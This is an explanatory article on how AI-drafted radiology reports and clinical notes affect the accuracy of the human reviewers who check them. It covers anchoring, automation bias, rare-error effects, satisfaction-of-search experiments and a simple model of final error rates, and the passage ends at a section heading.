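# How AI-written drafts affect the people who check them

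## What is a person asked to do when checking a draft, and how is success measured?

AI systems now write first versions of radiology reports, replies to patients, translations, data labels and computer code, and a person often has to check them before anyone relies on them. Here, a draft is a complete or nearly complete piece of work that a reviewer is asked to check, correct and approve. The reviewer is responsible for the final version. Hospitals and translation agencies have reason to care whether a nearly finished draft makes reviewers worse at finding its errors. The question also matters for scalable oversight, the effort to keep human supervision of AI reliable when the work is too hard or too plentiful for people to check unaided. Radiologists have studied their own mistakes for decades, so the basic ideas are easiest to explain with an X-ray.

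Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department short of breath, and an AI system writes the report on the chest X-ray. The report correctly describes the heart, the bones and the position of a tube, but it leaves out a pneumothorax, air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. A radiologist opens the image beside the report, which they have to sign. Every sentence in the report is true, but none directs the radiologist to the pneumothorax. Human first readers make the same mistake. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whom an emergency department sent home after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax. A senior radiologist caught it on a second look, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later.

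Software for this kind of work is moving toward use in hospitals. In June, Reuter (2026) reported in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that Aidoc is developing a tool to write preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the tool its breakthrough designation, which speeds the agency's review but does not permit sale. Cognita had received the same status by March, according to Hall (2026) in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, and a third company announced its own in late November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Aidoc intends the radiologist to keep oversight and final approval, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*. A hospital can easily log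 that approval, but the log does not show how carefully the radiologist looked at the image.

### Three ways of working

A radiologist can look at the image and write the report from scratch, or start with the AI's text and edit it. A slower option is to commit to an opinion before seeing the AI's, then settle on a final answer. The six intensive-care physicians in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* did this. They recorded whether they saw a pneumothorax on each side of the chest, then looked at the same X-ray again with the AI's heatmap over it and recorded a final diagnosis. This order is useful for research because it preserves what each physician would have concluded alone.

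Regulators already treat the timing of the AI's output as a design choice. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers software that marks suspicious spots on an image, lists this timing, during the first reading or after it, among the factors that may affect a clinician's performance. Developers must show that the software improves the performance of the people who use it, not just that it performs well alone.

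Reports written "from scratch" seldom start from a blank page. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had three readers report 20 chest CT scans, sometimes from a simulated AI draft and sometimes from the standard template, which describes every organ as normal until the reader changes the text. For a patient with disease, that template is itself a bad draft, because it omits every abnormality. The study therefore compares two starting texts. The unaided arm of *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* comes closer to a blank page. Three radiologists wrote free text on 50 chest X-rays with no template or automatic completion, and reported the same 50 with AI help.

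### What counts as finding an error

The missing pneumothorax is an omission, an error in which the draft leaves out something that should be there. If the draft had described a rib fracture in a patient with sound ribs, the error would have been a false addition. A reviewer who reads "rib fracture" knows to check the ribs, but to find an omission, the reviewer has to search the whole image as though the draft did not exist. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinical conversations into notes, also says that omissions may be particularly hard to catch because the checker must recognise what is absent.

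The detection rate is the share of a draft's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects, but researchers count detections in different ways. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, a faulty report counted as detected if the radiologist found at least one error in it. If a report has three errors and the reviewer finds one, the detection rate is 100% when counted by report and 33% when counted by error. The radiologists in that test also read the reports without the images, so they could not notice if a report failed to mention a pneumothorax.

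Whether a checker edited a draft is a poor measure of whether they found its errors. In an experiment with primary care doctors and AI-written replies to patients, the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet they sent only 35% to 45% of those drafts entirely unedited, according to a summary published by epocrates. Some doctors must therefore have edited a draft without correcting its error.

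Measuring success also requires deciding what counts as an error. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists marked corrections in AI-written and original chest X-ray reports. Of the 369 corrections to the AI-written reports, 295 (80%) were each marked by only one radiologist, and agreement on the original reports was even lower. A reviewer who leaves such a sentence unchanged has missed an error by one radiologist's standard but not by another's. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors themselves, as Acosta and colleagues did when they used the language model GPT-4 to insert one to three mistakes into half of their drafts. They then know which errors they planted, but these may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a real system makes.

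### Reporting less without seeing less

Two older measures describe how well a person reads images. Sensitivity is the share of true abnormalities that the reader reports, and specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader correctly calls normal. Both depend on how well the reader spots abnormalities and on the decision threshold, which is how much evidence the reader wants before reporting a finding. Two readers with different thresholds may see the same faint shadow and write different reports.

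The table gives an invented example with 100 abnormal and 100 normal X-rays. The reader feels some degree of suspicion about each and reports a finding when the suspicion passes the threshold.

| Reader | Abnormal cases reported (sensitivity) | Normal cases called normal (specificity) | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual eye, usual threshold | 84 of 100 | 69 of 100 | 0.86 |
| Usual eye, stricter threshold | 69 of 100 | 84 of 100 | 0.86 |
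| Weaker eye, usual threshold | 69 of 100 | 69 of 100 | 0.76 |

The figures assume that suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, with the curve for abnormal cases 1.5 standard deviations higher for the usual eye and 1 higher for the weaker eye. The ROC curve in the last column plots sensitivity against specificity over all possible thresholds. The area under it measures how well the reader tells abnormal cases from normal ones, regardless of the threshold used. *Receiver operator characteristic analysis primer* (Eng, 2005) explains that this area equals the probability that the reader, shown one abnormal and one normal case at random, correctly picks out the abnormal one.

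Sensitivity falls from 84 to 69 in both the second row and the third, so someone who recorded only sensitivity could not distinguish them. In the second row, the reader has lost no ability but misses more and raises fewer false alarms. This happens with real radiologists too. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) added a simulated lung nodule to chest X-rays. The 20 radiologists then reported fewer of the other abnormalities, but their ROC accuracy and the time they spent looking did not change.

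A draft that doesn't mention the pneumothorax could cause harm in two ways. The radiologist may search less and never see the thin line at the edge of the lung, or may see it but want more evidence than usual before contradicting a finished report. Psychologists' terms for such influences include anchoring, in which a first opinion sways a later judgement, and automation bias, in which people follow a machine's output instead of searching for themselves. A detection rate alone can't show whether reviewers missed errors or saw them and were reluctant to correct them. It also doesn't count needless changes. A reviewer who rewrote every sentence of every draft might catch nearly all the errors but spoil many correct reports.

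### Two comparisons

If the radiologist signs the report without adding the pneumothorax, the draft may not have caused the miss, because some radiologists would have overlooked the pneumothorax anyway. To measure the draft's effect, a researcher has to compare readings made with the erroneous draft against readings of the same images with no draft. Many studies only give reviewers erroneous drafts and count the errors they miss. That count is useful to a hospital that has already decided to use drafts, but it cannot show that the drafts made reviewers less accurate.

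Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, collected the data for both comparisons, with one-word labels in place of written drafts. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, first with no AI and then beside the label "Normal" or "Abnormal". They believed that AI programs had produced the labels, which in fact the researchers had chosen. On four X-rays that showed lung cancer the label was wrongly "Normal", and on eight without cancer it was wrongly "Abnormal". These are the error rates of the five radiologists in the analysis on those X-rays, in the session where they expected the labels to stay in the patient's file:

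| Wrong label | Radiologist's error | Without AI | With the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" on a cancer | No follow-up scan | 2.7% | 33.0% |
| "Abnormal" on a healthy chest | Needless follow-up scan | 51.4% | 86.0% |

The radiologists ordered a needless scan in nearly every reading with a wrong "Abnormal" label (last column), but they also did so in about half of those cases without AI (the column beside it), so the labels explain only some of the needless scans. They missed the cancer in 33% of readings with a wrong "Normal" label and almost never without AI, so the labels account for about 30 of those 33 percentage points. The sample was small, with five readers and four cancers, and the session without AI always came first, but the direction of the effect is clear for both kinds of error.

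### The final error rate

Patients depend on the signed report, whatever became of the draft's errors along the way. Suppose for simplicity that each case holds at most one error. Let p be the share of cases in which the draft contains an error, d the detection rate, and i the share of all cases in which the reviewer adds an error that the draft did not have. A fraction 1 − d of the draft's errors survives the check, so:

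final error rate = p(1 − d) + i

Suppose a person working unaided errs in 10% of cases. That rate is high but plausible, since *RadCLARE* cites estimates for US radiology reports that average 3–5% daily and run as high as 10–15%. Let d be one third, since the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous replies, and let i be zero. If 10% of the drafts are wrong, the final error rate is 10% × 2/3, or 6.7%, and the person does better with the draft. If 20% are wrong, the final error rate is 13.3%, so the person would have done better alone, even though they removed a third of the drafts' errors.

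In the better of these two outcomes, the draft is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and right in 900. If the AI's mistakes fall on cases of ordinary difficulty, a person working without the draft would make about 10 errors in the 100 cases and 90 in the 900. With the draft, the person leaves 67 errors in the 100 cases and makes none in the 900. The draft therefore causes about 57 errors and prevents about 90. A draft can reduce the total number of errors even when it makes a person much worse at the cases it gets wrong.

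The break-even point follows from the formula. Write u for the person's unaided error rate. The draft helps when p(1 − d) + i is less than u, which rearranges to:

d > 1 − (u − i)/p

With u at 10% and i at zero, checking a draft that is wrong 20% of the time leaves fewer errors than doing the work unaided only if the reviewer catches more than half of the draft's errors. If the draft is wrong 40% of the time, the reviewer must catch more than three quarters. When p is 10%, the break-even point is zero, so catching any errors at all is a gain. When p is below 10%, the break-even point is negative, and even someone who signed the drafts unread would leave fewer errors than by doing the work personally.

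Current systems may be close to that point for chest X-rays. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large study in which evaluators found missed findings in 18.5% of ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports. They found false additions in 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively. With i at zero, the formula gives break-even detection rates of about 4% for omissions and 14% for false additions. These rates are rough because several evaluators rated the same reports, but even the doctors who caught only a third of erroneous replies would exceed both.

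The detection rate is not fixed at one third. *For the record* cites a case in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, which implies a detection rate of about 88% if the reviewers added no errors. At that rate, the drafts that were wrong 20% of the time would be wrong 2.5% of the time after review, instead of 13.3%.

The weakest assumption in the example is that i equals zero. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), the AI model alone outperformed the readers who had its help. A final error rate above p means that i is larger than pd, so the readers introduced more errors than they corrected. They were residents and medical students reading only 35 X-rays, so the result may not apply to experienced radiologists.

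The formula also explains why good average results don't show how well people detect errors in drafts. Huang and colleagues studied AI drafts in live use across a 12-hospital system, comparing 11,980 X-ray reports written from drafts with as many from before drafts were introduced. Reports took an average of 160 seconds with drafts and 189 without. When the radiologists' colleagues rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had begun as drafts, they found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports written from drafts and 16 of the others. Overall accuracy could be equal because the drafts did not affect the radiologists' vigilance, or because radiologists missed more errors in faulty drafts but made fewer of their own when the draft was right. The researchers could not tell which, because they could not compare an edited draft with an independent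 report on the same image.

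## Why might a draft hide its own errors?

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why a nearly finished draft could lead a reviewer to miss its errors, including anchoring on a first opinion and automation bias. Errors may also be so rare that the reviewer stops expecting them, or take more time to find than they seem worth. The reviewer may also mistake smooth writing for accurate writing. Several of these can happen at once, but they call for different remedies. In most of the founding experiments, participants estimated numbers, watched gauges or searched pictures for hidden objects rather than checking drafts, so applying the results to a radiologist signing a report requires a further inference.

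### Anchoring

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce an arbitrary number. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the number's effect.

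An unfinished calculation can act as an anchor too. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students may have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward, but not far enough.

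A reviewer subject to anchoring would reach a conclusion closer to the draft's than they would have reached alone. If the draft lists a lung nodule as 6 mm wide and the radiologist would have measured 9 mm, the radiologist might sign off on 7 mm. It is less obvious how anchoring applies to a draft that leaves out a pneumothorax, because there is no number to start from, so the anchor would have to be a general impression that the lungs are normal.

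Researchers disagree about why a first number has this effect. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people adjust away from it but stop too soon. Epley and Gilovich found in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) that people stop once they reach a plausible value. Someone who thinks any figure from 25% to 45% is plausible would stop at 25% when adjusting up from 10%, and at 45% when adjusting down from 65%.

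Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, objected that an anchor can influence people's estimates even when it is already plausible and they have no reason to adjust away from it. They cited an experiment in which believable prices between $65,900 and $83,900 swayed people's valuations of a house. The objection matters for reviewers because most drafts are plausible.

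Strack and Mussweiler proposed selective retrieval instead. In their account, a person deciding whether the Brandenburg Gate is taller than 150 metres imagines a gate that tall and recalls facts that fit. Those facts are still fresh when the person estimates the height. In their test, 32 people compared one dimension of the gate, or of Cologne Cathedral, with a high or low number, then estimated either the same dimension or a different one. Estimates after high and low numbers differed by 1.75 standard deviations when the dimension was the same, but by only 0.24 when it was different. If the number alone caused the effect, the two differences should have been about equal.

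On this account, a radiologist who reads "the lungs are clear" in a draft notices whatever fits clear lungs, and may mistake the faint line of a pneumothorax for a skin fold. But a wrong sentence about the heart should have little effect on how the radiologist reads the ribs.

In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich argued that both adjustment and selective retrieval occur. They thought people adjust from a number they came up with themselves and know is slightly wrong, as when someone estimates the boiling point of water on a mountain by starting from 100 °C. They argued that uncertain numbers from other people do not prompt this adjustment. A draft comes from someone else, so selective retrieval would better predict what reviewers do. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) found instead that people do adjust from numbers they are given, but that the adjustment is hard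 to detect when they are unsure which direction to go.

Later studies have raised doubts about both explanations. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reasoned that if people need time to adjust, those in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Four studies with 898 participants did not confirm this. Harris and colleagues (2019) failed to replicate a key result of the selective retrieval account. The effect of a first number is therefore better established than either explanation for it.

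Even that pull disappeared in two of the studies by Röseler and colleagues, where participants used a visual scale or chose between two options instead of giving the usual numerical answer. Deciding whether a pneumothorax is present is also a choice between two options, so the classic experiments may overstate how much anchoring affects that decision.

### Automation bias and complacency

Anchoring can happen even when people know the number came from spinning a wheel. Automation bias depends on the reviewer's trust in the machine. Psychologists also use the term "complacency" for monitoring a machine less closely than its reliability warrants.

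Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the participants then had to catch. They caught fewer of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it rose and fell. This difference did not appear in another group that only had to monitor the engine.

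Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed such experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and explained complacency by how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks gives more attention to the ones the machine is not doing. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that people cannot overcome it through simple practice.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) showed that a mostly reliable aid can make people worse at handling the cases it gets wrong. In a simulated flight, some participants had an automatic aid, and others had only the instruments and monitored them better. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, much as a checker might miss an omission in a draft. They also followed wrong recommendations that the instruments contradicted, much as a checker might accept a false addition.

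If the same thing happens with drafts, a radiologist with a ringing phone and 40 X-rays waiting should miss more errors than one with nothing else to do. An experiment in a quiet room could then understate the problem. The reviewer's beliefs about the source should also matter. A radiologist would probably check the same draft more carefully if told that a first-year student wrote it than if told that a trusted AI system did.

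### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An accurate AI makes few errors, so reviewers may miss a larger share of them than they would in poor drafts.

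Radiologists working alone already look for rare findings, and a good draft makes the ones they need to catch even rarer. Suppose that 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax and that the AI leaves it out of a tenth of those reports. A radiologist working alone would have a pneumothorax to find in 2% of cases, while a radiologist correcting drafts would have an omitted one to catch in only 0.2%.

In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

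If reviewers behaved like these players and 100 of every 10,000 drafts contained an error, 8 would still contain it after the check. If only 10 drafts contained an error, about 7 still would, so a tenfold improvement in the AI would hardly change the signed reports. The 2005 experiment gives a more hopeful result. At its miss rates, cutting the share of drafts with errors from 50% to 1% would cut the share of reports with surviving errors from 3.5% to 0.3%, even though reviewers would miss a larger share of the errors.

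When targets are rare, searchers in these experiments mostly require more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that the decision threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations when targets became rare, but people could tell targets from other objects about as well as before. The effect may be smaller in practice. The largest shifts came from small studies, which can be a sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger when searchers learned after each answer whether they were right, and radiologists seldom get feedback that quickly.

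Some of the misses are slips of the hand. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit and other objects. These are the miss rates for people who could and could not reverse their previous answer:

| Share of pictures with a tool | Could not correct | Could correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
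| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many participants had evidently noticed the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent". They averaged less than three seconds per picture, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such slips explain misses in radiology. The slips seem more likely when a reviewer approves short messages or data labels in quick succession.

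Slips cannot fully explain the rare-target effect, though. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence that trained radiologists are also susceptible to it. Giving up early does not fully explain the effect either. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, it appeared in a continuous search that participants could not end early.

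All these experiments used images. Wolfe and colleagues (2022) compare the typos people miss in proofreading with the targets they miss in visual search. The comparison makes it plausible that people also miss a larger share of errors in text when errors are rare, but it doesn't test whether they do.

### The cost of checking

A reviewer may also skip checks on purpose. Let q be the chance that a statement is wrong, s the chance that a check would catch the error, H the harm this would prevent, and c the cost of the reviewer's time. Checking is worthwhile when:

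q × s × H > c

Suppose checking a statement takes 20 seconds and catches half of all errors. If one statement in 100 is wrong, the reviewer makes 200 checks for each error caught, which takes about 67 minutes. If one in 1,000 is wrong, catching one error takes about 11 hours. An hour of checking is much easier to justify for finding a pneumothorax than for correcting a misspelled word.

A reviewer can reasonably check a good source less, but not if they overestimate the source or count the time saved and ignore the harm to the patient.

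*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), a survey of healthcare professionals, found that users of generative AI verified about 70% of the drafted text on average. Most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. Users who trusted the tools more verified less, while those who had encountered errors verified more. These results fit the idea that people save effort where they expect few errors, but the survey could not distinguish sensible skimming from complacency.

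*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns that a record of few edits can mean either that the draft was accurate or that the reviewer checked it carelessly. It also cites a study in which AI and people extracted data on hospital quality. Human error accounted for nearly half of their disagreements, so a reviewer who defers to the AI is sometimes right.

If reviewers miss errors mainly because they are saving effort, they should check more carefully when a missed error would have worse consequences for them. Such incentives should have less effect on anchoring, since paying people for accuracy did not weaken it in Tversky and Kahneman's study.

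### Fluent wording

People may take ease of reading as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read.

When a person writes a draft, good wording can be evidence that the content is right. A trainee who writes a muddled sentence about an X-ray may have been unsure what it showed. A language model can describe a nonexistent fracture as smoothly as a real one, so a reviewer who relies on wording would lose that warning sign.

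Researchers have barely tested whether fluent writing hides errors in AI text. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that fluent AI language may worsen automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. A direct test would compare how often people catch the same errors in polished and clumsy versions of a draft.

*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* (2026) raises the concern that as AI improves, it may make fewer obvious errors and leave subtler ones behind. This concern is based on a small trial with ChatGPT that its authors call inconclusive. Reviewers could then catch a smaller share of errors even if they were as careful as before. To tell whether a drop came from subtler errors or less careful reviewing, researchers would have to plant the same errors in drafts from better and worse systems.

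### Omissions and false additions

A draft shows reviewers where a false addition might be, but not where something is missing. Suppose a system covers 100 possible findings and its draft reports three. The radiologist can find any false additions by checking those three, but has to consider the other 97 to be sure that nothing is missing.

Several of the mechanisms would make this difference larger. A reviewer who wants to save time will check the three findings first. Any one of the other 97 is unlikely to have been wrongly left out of a given draft, so the reviewer has little reason to expect that omission. Satisfaction of search, in which a reader misses a second abnormality after finding a first, might add to the problem.

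A draft's wording also affects how easy its errors are to catch. A draft can miss a pneumothorax by saying nothing about it, by saying "the lungs are clear", or by saying "no pneumothorax". The last should be the easiest to catch because it is a false statement that prompts the radiologist to look in the right place. Researchers who count all three as the same missed finding could overlook a large difference in how hard they are to correct.

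Selective retrieval, by contrast, may make a false addition hard to reject even when it is easy to check. A radiologist who reads "rib fracture" may look in the right place and mistake a harmless shadow for a break. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, wrong "Abnormal" labels raised error rates about as much as wrong "Normal" labels did, so the results give no sign that missed findings do more damage than false alarms. However, the labels did not name a finding or a location, so they were a poor test of the argument about where to look.

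Omissions may also be more common than inventions before review. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites research on AI-written clinical notes that found rates of about 1.5% for invented content and 3.5% for omissions. If reviewers caught 80% of the inventions and 40% of the omissions, the signed notes would have rates of 0.3% and 2.1%, or seven times as many omissions as inventions.

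### Telling the explanations apart

A low detection rate fits all of these explanations, so researchers need to record more than the final text. Eye tracking can show whether the radiologist looked at the pneumothorax, but it cannot easily separate complacency from the rare-target effect, because both could end the search early. To separate them, researchers could give reviewers identical drafts but vary how the source is described. Complacency should change with the reviewer's trust in the source, but the rare-target effect should not unless the reviewer also expects a different number of errors.

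The table lists the result to expect under each explanation. These are inferences from the experiments above, and a real reviewer could show several of the patterns at once.

| Explanation | Gaze | Time spent | Errors missed most | If drafts contain more errors | If reviewers learn the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Reaches the abnormality, but the reviewer interprets it to fit the draft | Little change | Plausible errors on points that the draft covers | Little change in detection rate | Little change, since even a random number has a pull |
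| Automation bias and complacency | Spends less time on the image | Shorter, especially with competing tasks | Both types, wherever the reviewer relies on the machine | Detection improves if trust falls | Detection falls if reviewers trust the source |
| Rare errors | May leave early, or reach an abnormality that the reviewer then dismisses | Often shorter | The rarest kinds | Detection improves | Little change unless reviewers expect a different error rate |
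| Saving effort | Skips areas that seem safe | Shorter when stakes seem low | Errors that take long to check, including omissions | Detection improves once reviewers notice | Reviewers check a trusted source less |
| Fluent wording | Stays more on the text than on the image | Shorter for polished text | False statements in smooth prose | Little change if the wording stays smooth | Little change unless reviewers learn to distrust polish |

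## What does satisfaction of search show, and does it apply to drafts?

A radiologist who finds a nodule in one lung is more likely to miss a pneumothorax in the other. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, and they had studied it for decades before AI could write a report. A draft that names the nodule but omits the pneumothorax puts a reviewer in a similar position, because one abnormality is already identified and the other still has to be found. Whether the comparison holds depends on why radiologists fail to report the second abnormality, which has been harder to establish than the name suggests.

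### From a name to an experiment

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* credits the term "satisfaction of search" to W. J. Tuddenham, who wrote about reader error in *Radiology* in 1962. Tuddenham thought that finding one abnormality could satisfy a radiologist's search for meaning in the image, so the radiologist stopped looking. M. J. Smith made a similar argument in a 1967 book. According to a 2021 review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, nobody tested the idea for almost thirty years.

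Hospital records cannot easily show whether finding one abnormality makes a radiologist miss another, because a radiologist who reports only one of two might have missed the other anyway. A fair test compares how often radiologists find the same abnormality with and without a second one present.

In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) created that comparison artificially. They took images that contained a real abnormality, which they called a native lesion, and made a second version of each by adding a simulated nodule, a small round spot that could be a tumour. The nodule never overlapped the native lesion, so the lesion was identical in both versions. The researchers scored only responses to the native lesion. If readers did worse on it when the nodule was present, the nodule had to be the cause.

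They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which should not change if a reader only becomes more cautious. To draw the curve, researchers ask readers to rate their confidence in each abnormality they report. Counting only the definite findings gives one point, adding the probable ones gives a second, and adding the possible ones gives a third. The area is 0.5 for a reader who guesses and 1 for a reader who is never wrong.

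The average area fell when the nodules were present (P = 0.025, so a drop at least this large would be unlikely if the nodules made no difference). The evidence was weaker when the researchers combined all the readers into a single curve (P = 0.080), but the experiment still gave good reason to think that a nodule could make readers worse at detecting something else.

### Do readers stop too early?

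If Tuddenham was right, readers should finish sooner once they have found a nodule. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991), in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, timed ten people reading chest X-rays. A typical inspection lasted 46 seconds. On average, readers found the nodules at 18 seconds and the native lesions at 25, and made false alarms at 33. They kept looking for about 28 seconds after finding a nodule, and the total time was the same whether the X-ray had two lesions, one or none. They still missed more native lesions when there was a nodule.

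Readers might have spent those 28 seconds looking in the wrong places. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998) tested this in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* by tracking the eyes of 20 radiologists. When the radiologists missed a native abnormality, they had looked at the area around it for an average of 7.80 seconds on X-rays with a nodule and 7.45 seconds on those without. So in many of these misses, the radiologist had looked at the right place for several seconds.

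A radiologist who looks at a pneumothorax without reporting it may not recognise it, or may notice something odd and dismiss it. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues asked 20 readers to talk through what they were looking at. According to Adamo and colleagues, the readers' comments pointed more to failures of recognition than to conscious decisions. Talking also reduced the satisfaction of search effect, perhaps by making the readers more deliberate, so the method changed the behaviour it was meant to measure.

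The case against early stopping is weaker for CT scans, which a reader scrolls through slice by slice. In *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*, Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2013) added simulated nodules to chest CT scans and showed the scans to 32 radiology trainees in two experiments. The trainees missed more of the other abnormalities when the nodules were present. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they spent about 9 seconds longer on the slices with the nodule and about 12 seconds less on the rest. Total time hardly changed, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the nodules' effect on the search.

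Hollingworth and colleagues think the 1991 study may have had this problem. Its 46 seconds included the time readers spent examining and reporting the nodule, which could have hidden a shorter search for everything else. They designed a task that separated the time spent on the first find from the time spent searching for others. People looked for faint faces in pictures of dense forest. Some pictures contained a face that was hard to see, and others contained the same face plus an obvious one. Participants had an average of 30 seconds per picture.

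| Participants | Hard face found when alone | Hard face found with an obvious face present |
|---|---|---|
| 60 members of the public | 58.3% | 48.1% |
| 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% |

When the hard face was the only one, members of the public who missed it searched for 16.5 seconds. When they had already found the obvious face, they gave up on the hard one after 12.8 seconds, excluding the time they took to report the obvious face. People who searched longer after a first find also tended to lose less accuracy on the hard face.

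These results make it likely that people stop early in some tasks, especially when they are short of time and cannot tell whether they have searched everywhere. The results do not overturn the eye-tracking result for chest X-rays, where radiologists looked at the abnormality and still missed it. An X-ray fits on one screen, whereas a CT scan has many slices that a reader can hurry past. A long AI-written document may be more like the CT scan.

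Researchers have proposed two other causes, and Adamo and colleagues found some support for both. One is that finding a nodule prepares the reader to see more nodules and makes other abnormalities harder to notice. In simulated baggage searches, people missed fewer second items when the two items looked alike. The other is that a first find uses up attention and memory. People were better at finding a second target when the first disappeared from the screen as soon as they found it.

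### A stricter threshold

In the 2015 experiment by Berbaum and colleagues, the added nodules made radiologists more reluctant to report other abnormalities (P < 0.001) but did not measurably reduce their accuracy (P = 0.93). The experiment repeated the earlier ones with digital images instead of film. Half of its 64 X-rays contained native abnormalities, including two pneumothoraces.

The researchers also reanalysed their film experiments from 1990 and 2000. The table gives reporting rates halfway between the radiologists' strictest and most lenient thresholds. A false report is a report of an abnormality, other than a nodule, that was not there.

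| Experiments | Native abnormalities reported: no nodule | With nodule | False reports: no nodule | With nodule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, 1990 and 2000 | 52.0% | 45.4% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Digital, 2015 | 34.6% | 29.0% | 11.5% | 7.5% |

Adding a nodule reduced both correct and false reports of other abnormalities in every case, as a stricter decision threshold would. For example, a radiologist might report a faint line at the edge of the lung as a possible pneumothorax if the X-ray looked otherwise normal, but leave it out if the X-ray also showed a nodule. In the film experiments, readers became stricter and also lost some of their ability to detect the other abnormalities. In the 2015 study, the stricter threshold explained the whole effect.

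The researchers could not say why the effect had changed, but they suggested that radiologists' training and practice might have played a part, since film had given way to digital images and CT had become much more common. The stricter threshold appeared again in *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, even though a spoken checklist guided the radiologists around the image. Adamo and colleagues also cite a study of tired radiologists that found the same pattern.

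Readers in the CT study also made fewer false reports, and their ROC area did not change, but they spent less time on the slices that had no abnormality. A reader who skips part of a scan reports neither the real abnormalities in it nor any false ones, so skipping can look like a stricter threshold. Berbaum and colleagues ruled this out for the 2015 X-rays because inspection time had not changed (P = 0.58). But they measured total time, which in the CT study had concealed the shorter search of slices with no abnormality.

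Which explanation is right matters for patients. If the radiologist never looked at the edge of the lung, a second look might find the pneumothorax. If the radiologist saw the line and thought it too faint to mention, a second look would change little unless the radiologist also became more willing to report doubtful findings, which would lead to more false alarms.

### Missed second targets outside radiology

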